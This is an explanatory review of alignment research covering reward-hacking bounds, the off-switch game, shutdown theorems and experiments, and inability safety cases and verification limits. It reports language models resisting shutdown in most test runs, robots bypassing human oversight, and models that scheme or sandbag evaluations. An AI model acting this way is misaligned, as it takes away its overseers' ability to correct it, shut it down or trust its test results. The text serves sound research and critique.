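### Rare states and the claim that hacking is inevitable

Nayebi's stronger claims depend on D, the number of states. For methods in which no single bit changes the agents' beliefs too sharply, and in which they first settle on common starting beliefs in a particular way, the lower bound becomes

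M · N² · (D·ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart their beliefs are at the start. With five objectives, ten agents and a ν of 0.5, a task with a million states needs about 250 million bits. With 2^100 states, the number is hopeless. Pretraining could help here by giving a model beliefs close to people's. If ν fell to 0.001, the figure for a million states would drop to about 500,000.

The number of states, D, need not matter if the agents share starting beliefs. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites Scott Aaronson's result that two such agents can agree after a number of messages that depends only on the permitted error and chance of failure. Nayebi reasonably considers shared starting beliefs unrealistic for people and AI systems, but the result shows that a large D isn't an obstacle by itself.

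Another bound concerns agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a rare state, they may need at least 1/ν samples before they can exchange messages. Nayebi considers a case in which ν is about e^(−D), so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states.

The proofs of these bounds show that, in some cases, agents with a limited number of messages or samples can't find every disagreement, so a reward may remain wrong in rare states. They don't show that an agent will reach those states or gain anything there. They therefore support a weaker claim than Nayebi's conclusion that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

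The exponential case is also extreme. Ten on-off sensors give 1,024 states, and e^(−1,024) is about 10^(−445). An event with that probability will never happen by chance. For a state with a probability of one in a million, by the same argument, we need about a million samples, which is often feasible. But an agent can also reach a rare state deliberately. If it finds a high proxy reward there, it will try to return, so a state that almost never appears in testing can become common after training.

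Nayebi gives an even larger figure for agents that must imitate ideal reasoners convincingly. With only two agents, one task and very loose tolerances, the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. This is a guaranteed upper bound on the running time of one procedure, and it doesn't show that another procedure would need nearly as long.

### Few objectives and targeted tests

Nayebi advises giving AI systems a small number of objectives that people can agree on, and concentrating testing on the situations where mistakes matter most. The bounds support this advice only loosely. The basic overhead grows in proportion to the number of objectives, M, so moving from five to ten only doubles it, and the theorem doesn't identify a safe number. A stronger reason to keep the list short may be that people can check a short list more carefully.

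Targeted testing can find rare dangers that random testing is likely to miss. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 ordinary uses. Ten thousand random tests have only about a 10 percent chance of including it, but testers who know what to look for can create it in every test. Nayebi recommends setting a separate error limit for each critical area and using adversarial sampling, in which testers search for inputs that make the agent fail.

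Such tests can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, so designers also need a way to correct an agent whose reward turns out to be wrong. Nayebi proposes a small set of objectives built around corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

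## When an agent will let itself be switched off

An agent that maximizes reward often has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it gets no reward afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others proposed to remove this reason by making agents uncertain about what people want. This uncertainty can make an agent accept shutdown, but only if several other conditions also hold.

### The off-switch game

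*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what the person wants. The robot is considering one action. It can take the action at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an agent's action is worth +1 to a person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and only the person knows which. Acting at once yields 0.2 on average. If the agent first lets the person decide, a person who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 on average.

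If the robot knew that the action was worth +1, acting and waiting would both yield 1, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in this game, with a perfectly rational person, the robot never loses by waiting. It gains if and only if it thinks the action could be good and could be bad.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting then yields 0.6 · (1 − e) − 0.4 · e, which is 0.6 − e. Acting at once yields 0.2, so the robot no longer gains by waiting once e reaches 0.4, even though it is as uncertain as before.

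More generally, a robot that gives its action a probability p of being good, where p is at least one half, gains by waiting only if the person's chance of error, e, is below the robot's own, 1 − p. It therefore defers only to people it considers less likely to be wrong than itself. If it is 99 percent sure, the person must err less than 1 percent of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a similar result for robots that learn from people's choices. When people are boundedly rational, such a robot remains under their supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what they want.

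Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give an exact condition for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot gains by waiting if and only if

σ² · S > |μ| · C.

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person pressed the switch at random, S would be zero and the robot would never gain by waiting. Suppose μ is 1, and the person allows an action worth 1 about 73 percent of the time and an action worth −1 about 27 percent of the time. With the curve Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for human error, the robot then gains by waiting only if σ is more than about 1.4. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend the analysis to any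 belief and any pattern of human error, and find that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

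### Uncertainty as a safety method

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives leads to safer designs. Russell later built a general approach on this idea, in which a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which it starts out uncertain about and learns from human behavior. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three approaches to making agents accept shutdown: making them uncertain about their objectives, making them indifferent to shutdown, and making them act as if shutdown will never happen.

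People who describe uncertainty as the solution often leave out the condition about human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated it openly, and they argued that a robot should sometimes overrule people. For example, they said a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises the more serious problem that the robot's model of human preferences may contain a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, which would make the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

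The faulty robot is still uncertain and learns from what the person tells it. But it rates the risky action higher in both cases, so no instruction changes its choice. The person loses 50 about 5 percent of the time, and loses about 1 on average even with the best possible instructions. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying it would be a mistake.

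If designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. This yields 0.9 on average. This approach fails if the robot can avoid the states in which it would receive the command. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when working properly. If the reward equals what it would otherwise have earned, the robot allows shutdown when avoiding the button would slightly reduce its total reward, but not when avoiding it would slightly increase that total.

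The theorems about the off-switch game hold, but they assume that the robot draws correct conclusions from the evidence. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button mainly when other safeguards have failed, so the button should depend on as little as possible, such as one small verified module. This is a strong argument against relying on the robot's uncertainty alone, but uncertainty may still be useful in a robot that also has a hard-coded switch.

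### A robot that has learned enough

Even a robot with a correct model may stop deferring as it learns, which alignment researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one -1, and being switched off 0. The robot has watched someone until it is 98 percent sure that its action is good, and the person errs 5 percent of the time. Acting has an expected value of 0.96 and waiting for the person to decide has one of 0.93, so the robot acts.

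The robot may also have other ways to learn. In the first example, suppose it can run a test that gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. If it disables the switch, runs the test and follows the result, it gets 0.59 on average, compared with 0.55 if it waits for a person who errs 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

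Their main reply is that a robot with precise knowledge of what the person wants should prevent the person's mistakes. They add that designers must represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. This is a good reply if the robot's confidence is justified, but the robot with Carey's sign error is just as confident in its choice and can't detect the error from its own calculations. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far designers can trust the robot's model of human preferences.

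### When each side has private information

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. In its first example, a robot has a program that will delete some files on a person's computer. The robot knows whether the program is legacy or modern code, and the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

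| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the program only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 1.75. A robot that shares the person's goals therefore has a reason to run legacy code without waiting, even though the person is perfectly rational.

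Giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. In a second example, the system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot does best to wait with both types, for an average of 1. When the person can see the whole number, the robot does best to run type A at once and wait only with type B, for an average of about 1.33. The person can then infer from the robot's waiting that the program is type B, and block it only on version 1.0. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which the robot defers less when it has less information itself.

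Always waiting can provably be optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, or if the robot can report everything it sees. In the first example, a robot that could name the type of code would always wait, and the average would rise to 2. Partial reporting is less reliable, because in some games letting the robot send one more kind of message makes the robot go from always waiting to almost never waiting.

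These conditions are sufficient, and they assume that asking does not reduce utility. In the original example, the robot gains 0.4 in utility by waiting for a person who makes no mistakes, so it acts without asking if each question reduces utility by more than that.

Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that bypasses people only when this gives them a better result on average can still be a concern, because the payoff in such a model may leave out some of what people care about. They don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice.

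### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems that apply to agents whether or not they try to help people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains and criticizes the main one. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it stays on and 4 if it is shut down. If it leaves the button alone, people will press it with probability 0.3, so its expected utility is 8.2. If it can lower that probability to 0.1, it gets 9.4, and if it raises the probability to 0.9, it gets 4.6, so it tries to prevent people from pressing the button.

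Thornley proves that any agent satisfying six assumptions will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers the outcome of staying on, and will cause the button to be pressed whenever it prefers the outcome of being shut down. It will therefore reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes. Most of the assumptions are ordinary consistency requirements, such as transitivity. The last is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered.

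Benavoli and colleagues summarize a second result, that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference between staying on and being switched off. Designers could try to make the agent value both outcomes at exactly 10. But if it then found a way to get 11 by staying on, it would again have a reason to protect itself.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns when people ask it to shut down. Suppose the request convinces the agent in the example that staying on carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −100. Staying on is then worth −1, so the agent prefers shutdown. An agent that cares about following requests would also violate the last assumption, because it would mind having interfered with the button.

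Both points show that the theorem doesn't prove that every capable agent is hard to shut down. But they hold only if the agent cares about human preferences and interprets the request correctly, so the agent could still make the kind of error Carey described. Thorstad thinks that showing an agent is imperfectly aligned falls far short of showing that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Defenders of the theorem would need a separate argument for the second claim.

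Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. The theorem concerns an agent in an unfamiliar situation that can shut down or move to other states it never saw in training. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the rewards of two states turns any reward function that favors shutdown into one that doesn't. With many states to swap, most reward functions consistent with the training data favor staying on. But concluding that a trained agent will probably resist shutdown requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of these functions. As Thorstad points out, this is implausible because agents generalize from similar situations.

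Experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved math problems and learned partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Unclear instructions may therefore have caused much of the resistance.

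### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recommend that an agent have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. In ten steps, it might prefer collecting three coins to collecting two, but have no preference between either of these results and any result that takes 20 steps. It would then have no reason to give anything up to make its run longer or shorter.

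To train this behavior, they lower the reward for a length each time the agent chooses it again. If each repetition multiplied the reward by 0.9, a length the agent had already chosen twice would earn 81 percent as much as an equally good result at a length it hadn't chosen. The agent can't keep track of its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing lengths at random and collecting as many coins as possible within each. In the first experiments, simple agents in small grid worlds learned to do both.

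Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural-network agents and to two language models with 8 billion parameters. The neural-network agents scored 11 and 18 percent higher on usefulness, depending on the training algorithm, than agents with a conventional reward. Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models an unfamiliar test in which they could pay to influence when they would be shut down:

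| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

A perfectly neutral agent would never give anything up to influence when it is shut down, so the training worked only partly. It worked much better when the model always made its most likely choice. These models are small and the task is artificial, so the results are weak evidence about how capable agents with a strong reason to stay on would behave. The argument that neutral agents will accept shutdown is also informal, and Thornley and colleagues call it plausible.

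Thorstad's main criticism is that neutrality makes agents less useful. Cullen and colleagues' usefulness score compares an agent with the best possible agent for runs of the same length, so it doesn't count what an agent loses by choosing a short run. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or delay shutdown and collect two coins in five steps. An ordinary agent gets two coins, while a neutral one chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. Both agents get a perfect score. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. With two equally likely lengths, the loss can't exceed half the coins, but with ten it could approach 90 percent.

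### Five ranked objectives

The off-switch game makes deference depend on the robot's uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewards deference directly. This is the small set of objectives that Nayebi proposes in response to the bounds on how much communication it takes to agree on many. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, listed from highest weight to lowest:

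- **Deference** is +1 if the agent proposes its action and waits, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
- **Switch access** is 0 if the off switch stays as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
- **Truthfulness** is +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Caution** is 0 if the agent leaves other options open, and falls as low as −1 if it closes them off.
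- **Task reward** lies between −B and B.

Call the weights w1 to w5. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the game the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has minimal impact, provided that the weights descend in order and

w1 > w3 + w4/2 + B · w5,

w3 > w4/2 + B · w5,

w4 > (2B/c) · w5.

Here c is the size of the smallest possible caution penalty. The first gap comes from comparing waiting with acting in the worst case. Waiting raises the deference score by 2, which adds 2 · w1 to the weighted total. At worst, the agent also goes from truth to lies, from no impact to maximum impact, and from the best task reward to the worst, which together lower the total by 2 · w3 + w4 + 2B · w5. Comparing this gain with the loss and halving both sides gives the condition. Switch access has no gap of its own because waiting never disables the switch.

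With B = 1, c = 0.1 and w5 = 1, the fourth weight must exceed 20. The weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the conditions. If the smallest penalty were 0.01, the fourth weight would have to exceed 200.

These gaps are sufficient, but Nayebi doesn't prove that they are necessary, and in many cases they aren't. If an agent can wait without lying or increasing its impact, its deference weight only has to outweigh the task reward. In the example, a weight above 1 would then be enough, compared with 33.5 under the general condition.

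Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all the standard criteria for corrigibility across a certain class of environments. The weighted sum is a single number, so the result applies to it too. In the impossibility proof, the agent can permanently replace its reward with a larger constant, which it cannot do in the single-round game.

An agent that follows these rules asks before every action, so its safety depends on the answers. Nayebi gives an example in which every action is harmful and the person approves all of them. The agent is perfectly corrigible, but the person is worse off. To rule this out, Nayebi uses a theorem from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). Under the theorem, the person is no worse off on average if the agent obeys, the person stops it whenever its action looks worse than shutdown, and immediate shutdown does no harm on average. These conditions are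 also sufficient but not necessary.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Each safety margin must then exceed everything the agent could gain or lose later. Nayebi estimates that weights alone can achieve this only if the discount factor is below 1/3, or even lower if small impacts count. The true limit is below 1/9, because the first three weights must all exceed the fourth, and those three weights also add to what is at stake later. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

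Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the agent's scores or plans contain errors. The bound is proportional to the size of the errors but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.1, ten rounds multiply the bound by about a billion, so it is informative only if the errors are tiny.

### Strict ranking under uncertainty

Nayebi describes the five scores as ranked, so that no amount of task reward can make up for a loss of safety. Benavoli and colleagues also propose a strict ranking, in which evading a shutdown order is infinitely worse than failing at a task.

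A reader of Nayebi's work pointed out a difficulty with ranking an agent's priorities strictly. In an uncertain world, nearly every action slightly changes the probability of meeting the top priority. Suppose one plan keeps the off switch working with probability 0.999999 and completes the task, while another keeps it working with probability 0.9999991 and achieves nothing. An agent with strictly ranked priorities must choose the second plan, and it would almost never consider the task at all.

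Finite weights avoid this paralysis but sometimes let lower priorities outweigh higher ones. With the weights above, the difference in the switch's reliability is worth about 0.000002, so any noticeable task reward outweighs it, which is probably what designers want in this case. Nayebi's proof rules out such trade-offs involving caution by assuming a smallest possible penalty. If penalties can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight satisfies the third gap.

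Nayebi replied that the four safety scores test the current step and don't require long-range predictions. The agent earns the deference score by waiting, whatever happens later, and only the task reward depends on the distant future. This answers the objection for an agent that works this way. The reader who raised it agreed, but noted that designers would still have to build an AI system that is short-sighted about safety scores and far-sighted about its task.

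## Necessary conditions in safety cases and impossibility claims

Nayebi's guarantees cover an idealized agent. Companies that use real language models have no such proof, so they have to argue for safety from evidence. They often argue that some capability is a necessary condition for a harm and that their model seems to lack it. Critics sometimes cite theorems to argue that nobody could ever verify an advanced AI system.

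### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The premises of an inability case are that the harm requires a certain capability and that the model lacks it. If both are true, the model can't cause the harm, whatever its goals are. This appeals to developers because they don't have to show that the model is aligned.

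The logic is valid, so any doubt about the conclusion comes from the premises. Suppose developers are 99 percent sure that the model lacks the capability but only 70 percent sure that the harm requires it. The chance that both premises hold is then between 69 and 70 percent, and better tests for the capability can't raise it above 70 percent.

The best-known example is Google DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) made in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model used inside the company would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its circumstances. They concluded from their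 tests that Gemini almost certainly couldn't cause such harm.

Since the harm is supposed to require both capabilities, the safety case holds if the model lacks either one. Suppose the tests leave a 10 percent chance that the model has enough stealth and a 20 percent chance that it has enough awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 2 percent. If every model with enough stealth also has enough awareness, the chance is 10 percent. Both capabilities probably depend on general reasoning ability, so designers shouldn't count on the lower figure.

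*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument using methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little input from Google DeepMind. They praised its clear structure but found that neither premise had enough support to justify deploying a model. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to make a deployment decision or meant it only as research, so they may have held the original paper to a stricter standard than it needed to meet.

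### Whether the harm requires the capability

The original argument for the first premise was an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the same skill to sabotage one. Barrett and colleagues found no case studies or formal threat modeling behind this claim. They also doubted the analogy, because AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and may all fail in the same way at once.

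They offered two counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything and a single change got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

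The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital lost less than the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe economic harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could do the same on purpose. But a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an honest mistake, which probably requires much less stealth than the most capable humans have.

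The stealth a model needs also depends on who checks its work. If a company's engineers stop reading the code a model writes, a model that is bad at hiding its actions can insert a harmful change unnoticed. The capability threshold can therefore fall even if the model doesn't change.

The reviewers found that the literature cited in the safety case supports the claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but doesn't establish that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm.

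Even a sound inability case covers only harms that need the missing capability. A model that can't scheme may still cause severe harm by mistake, or by helping someone who intends it. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged a similar limit in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, where the evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require long, reliable and undetected action, but less about other harms.

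### Whether tests would reveal the capability

Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the capabilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks because it lacked the skills being tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the capabilities that matter in real use. The tests of awareness were narrow, and the case didn't specify which tools or how much stored memory the model would have once deployed.

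Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous capability before testing, and models without the capability fail the tests for it 95 percent of the time. If models with the capability fail only 20 percent of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 2.3 percent, but if they fail 80 percent of the time, it lowers the chance only to 8.6 percent.

A capable model might fail because it is sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The reviewers noted that the case doesn't rule this out. To sandbag strategically, a model has to realize that it is being tested, which is itself a form of situational awareness. So the tests are least reliable for the models they are supposed to catch. As in Santos-Grueiro's analysis of models that detect tests, more tests of the same kind won't fix this.

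The same concern came up when METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. The report includes an inability claim that the model couldn't undermine its own alignment assessment. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the assessment. METR was more confident in its conclusion about the risk because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

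### What happens when a model passes the threshold

An inability case expires as models improve. Google DeepMind's case covers the model's immediate successors within four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would more than double in the four months the case covers.

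Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are trying to build many of the capabilities that would invalidate the case. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people believe all make a model more useful, but they also help with stealth. The reviewers recommend that developers state in advance what observed behavior would end the case, and tie the case to a particular model version, deployment and set of capability thresholds. A change in the model's tools or users, or a jump in its test results, should trigger a new assessment. They also warn against treating a capability as simply present or absent, since a model may have part of it.

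Developers still relied on inability in the second half of 2026. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. Many of the later claims depend on this one. If models could hide misconduct, the absence of observed severe misconduct would be much weaker evidence that none had occurred. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly with scale.

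Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it doesn't independently measure what the models can do.

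If limited capability is the main reason for thinking a model safe, that reason disappears once the model passes the threshold, but passing it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Suppose the probability of a harm is the product of three numbers: the chance that the model is capable of it, the chance that a capable model attempts it, and the chance that the safeguards then fail. With values of 2 percent, 1 percent and 10 percent, the risk is 1 in 50,000. If the model becomes certainly capable and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, but the estimate now depends entirely on the chance of an attempt and the chance that the safeguards fail. Treating the threshold as proof of danger would mistake a necessary condition for a sufficient one, which is the first of the misreadings described at the start.

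Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows the difference. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company expects self-improving AI may start to become a problem when AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said that its models hadn't reached this point, though with less confidence than before. Its best task-based tests in this area can no longer support an inability claim because, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they have saturated, which means that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

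In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. Days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Crossing a threshold is a reason to look for other evidence of safety, and models that cross it can still pose a low risk.

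Some people inside the companies expect the argument from limited covert capabilities to fail too. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) quotes an unnamed researcher who predicts that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully." This is one person's forecast, but if it came true, an argument from inability would be hard to sustain. Developers would then have to show that the model won't try to cause harm, or that their safeguards would stop it.

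### From every program to this program

The impossibility claim starts from a theorem in computer science. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, ask whether a checking program could determine, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm people. They prove that no such checker exists:

- Take any harmless program T, and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
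- The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes.
- A perfect harm checker would therefore reveal whether any such T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody can verify a particular AI system. It shows that every checker fails on some program, but that program can differ from one checker to the next. No single program defeats every checker in the theorem's sense, because for any given system, either a checker that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "harmful" is right.

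These checkers are useless because nobody knows which one to believe. People need a proof about the single system, and the theorem doesn't rule one out. Such a proof isn't always possible. Mathematicians have written programs that never finish if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, but in that case the axioms can't prove that the programs never finish. To rule out a proof for a given AI system, someone would have to show that it is like these programs.

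Designers also have two advantages over the checker in the theorem. They can choose which program to build, so they can build one with a fixed time limit, which is certain to finish. They can also use a checker that sometimes rejects safe programs. A checker that rejects any program that might reach the harmful action will reject the program in the proof whether or not T finishes. If T runs forever, the rejection is unnecessary but harmless.

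The theorem is more relevant to an AI system that writes and runs new programs, because the designers can't inspect them all in advance. They would have to limit what any of these programs can do, for example by running them on an isolated computer. The guarantee would then depend on the isolation and on the people who manage it.

### What "No Certificate for Alignment" proves

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) argues more broadly that no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once when alignment means behaving correctly on an unlimited range of inputs. A sound method never certifies a misaligned system, a complete method never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable method's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

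The first of two theorems is about systems that can run any program. It uses Rice's theorem, which generalizes Turing's result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. Agarwal acknowledges that this doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows (limits on how much text they can process at once) and finite numerical precision. The relevant result for these models is that verifying neural networks is NP-hard, so no method is fast on every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

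The second theorem limits what a fixed set of tests can show. In the main example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if it is above the system's cutoff. The system counts as aligned if the cutoff is at most 0.05. Systems with cutoffs of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who never tries such an input can't tell them apart. This is the two-environment argument again. Agarwal proves that for any n fixed tests, there is a standard (a maximum allowed cutoff) for which a sound tester must reject aligned systems across a range of cutoffs at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. That is 5 percent of the whole range for 9 tests and 0.05 percent for 999.

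This bound is weaker than it looks because, in the proof, the standard is chosen after the tester has chosen the tests. A tester who knows that the standard is 0.05 needs only one test, the input 0.05. If the system outputs 1, its cutoff is below 0.05 and it is aligned. The test misjudges only a system whose cutoff is exactly 0.05.

The proof also assumes that the verifier sees only outputs. A verifier that could read the system's parameters would look up the cutoff. So the second theorem limits what testing from outside can establish, but it doesn't rule out methods that analyze the network itself.

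### Guarantees that remain

Agarwal uses the result to show what designers can still achieve, which is the most useful part of the paper. If they give up speed, exact methods can verify small controllers and other components of moderate size. If they give up full coverage, they can certify behavior on a limited range of inputs.

An experiment in the paper tries the second option on a network with 32 hidden units. The method, interval bound propagation, computes limits that the output can't exceed for any input in a given range, so it covers infinitely many inputs at once. It certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the intended area. At 64 percent and above, the limits were too loose to be conclusive. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the second theorem, but the method uses the network's parameters, which that theorem's proof doesn't account for. Dividing the area into smaller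 boxes and checking each one would probably certify more.

Designers can also accept a small probability of error. If a system passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, designers can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such situations. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and someone can recognize a failure. Agarwal notes that evaluators have no perfect measure of alignment, so they score systems on proxies.

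Sometimes it is easier to verify something smaller than the agent, such as the safeguard that Yun and colleagues use to replace risky actions. But their proof requires exact knowledge of the system's dynamics. Nobody has that knowledge, or a formal definition of "aligned", for a language model with internet access. These are better reasons than undecidability to doubt that anyone will soon prove a chatbot safe.

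Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure applies to an internal set of test prompts and is not a guarantee about the model's behavior on other prompts. Theorists who derive bounds, as Nayebi does for rare states, could follow the same rule.

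### What a model of extinction must include

Some public arguments claim that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would need in order to test such arguments. They focus on the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and they take no position on whether it is true.

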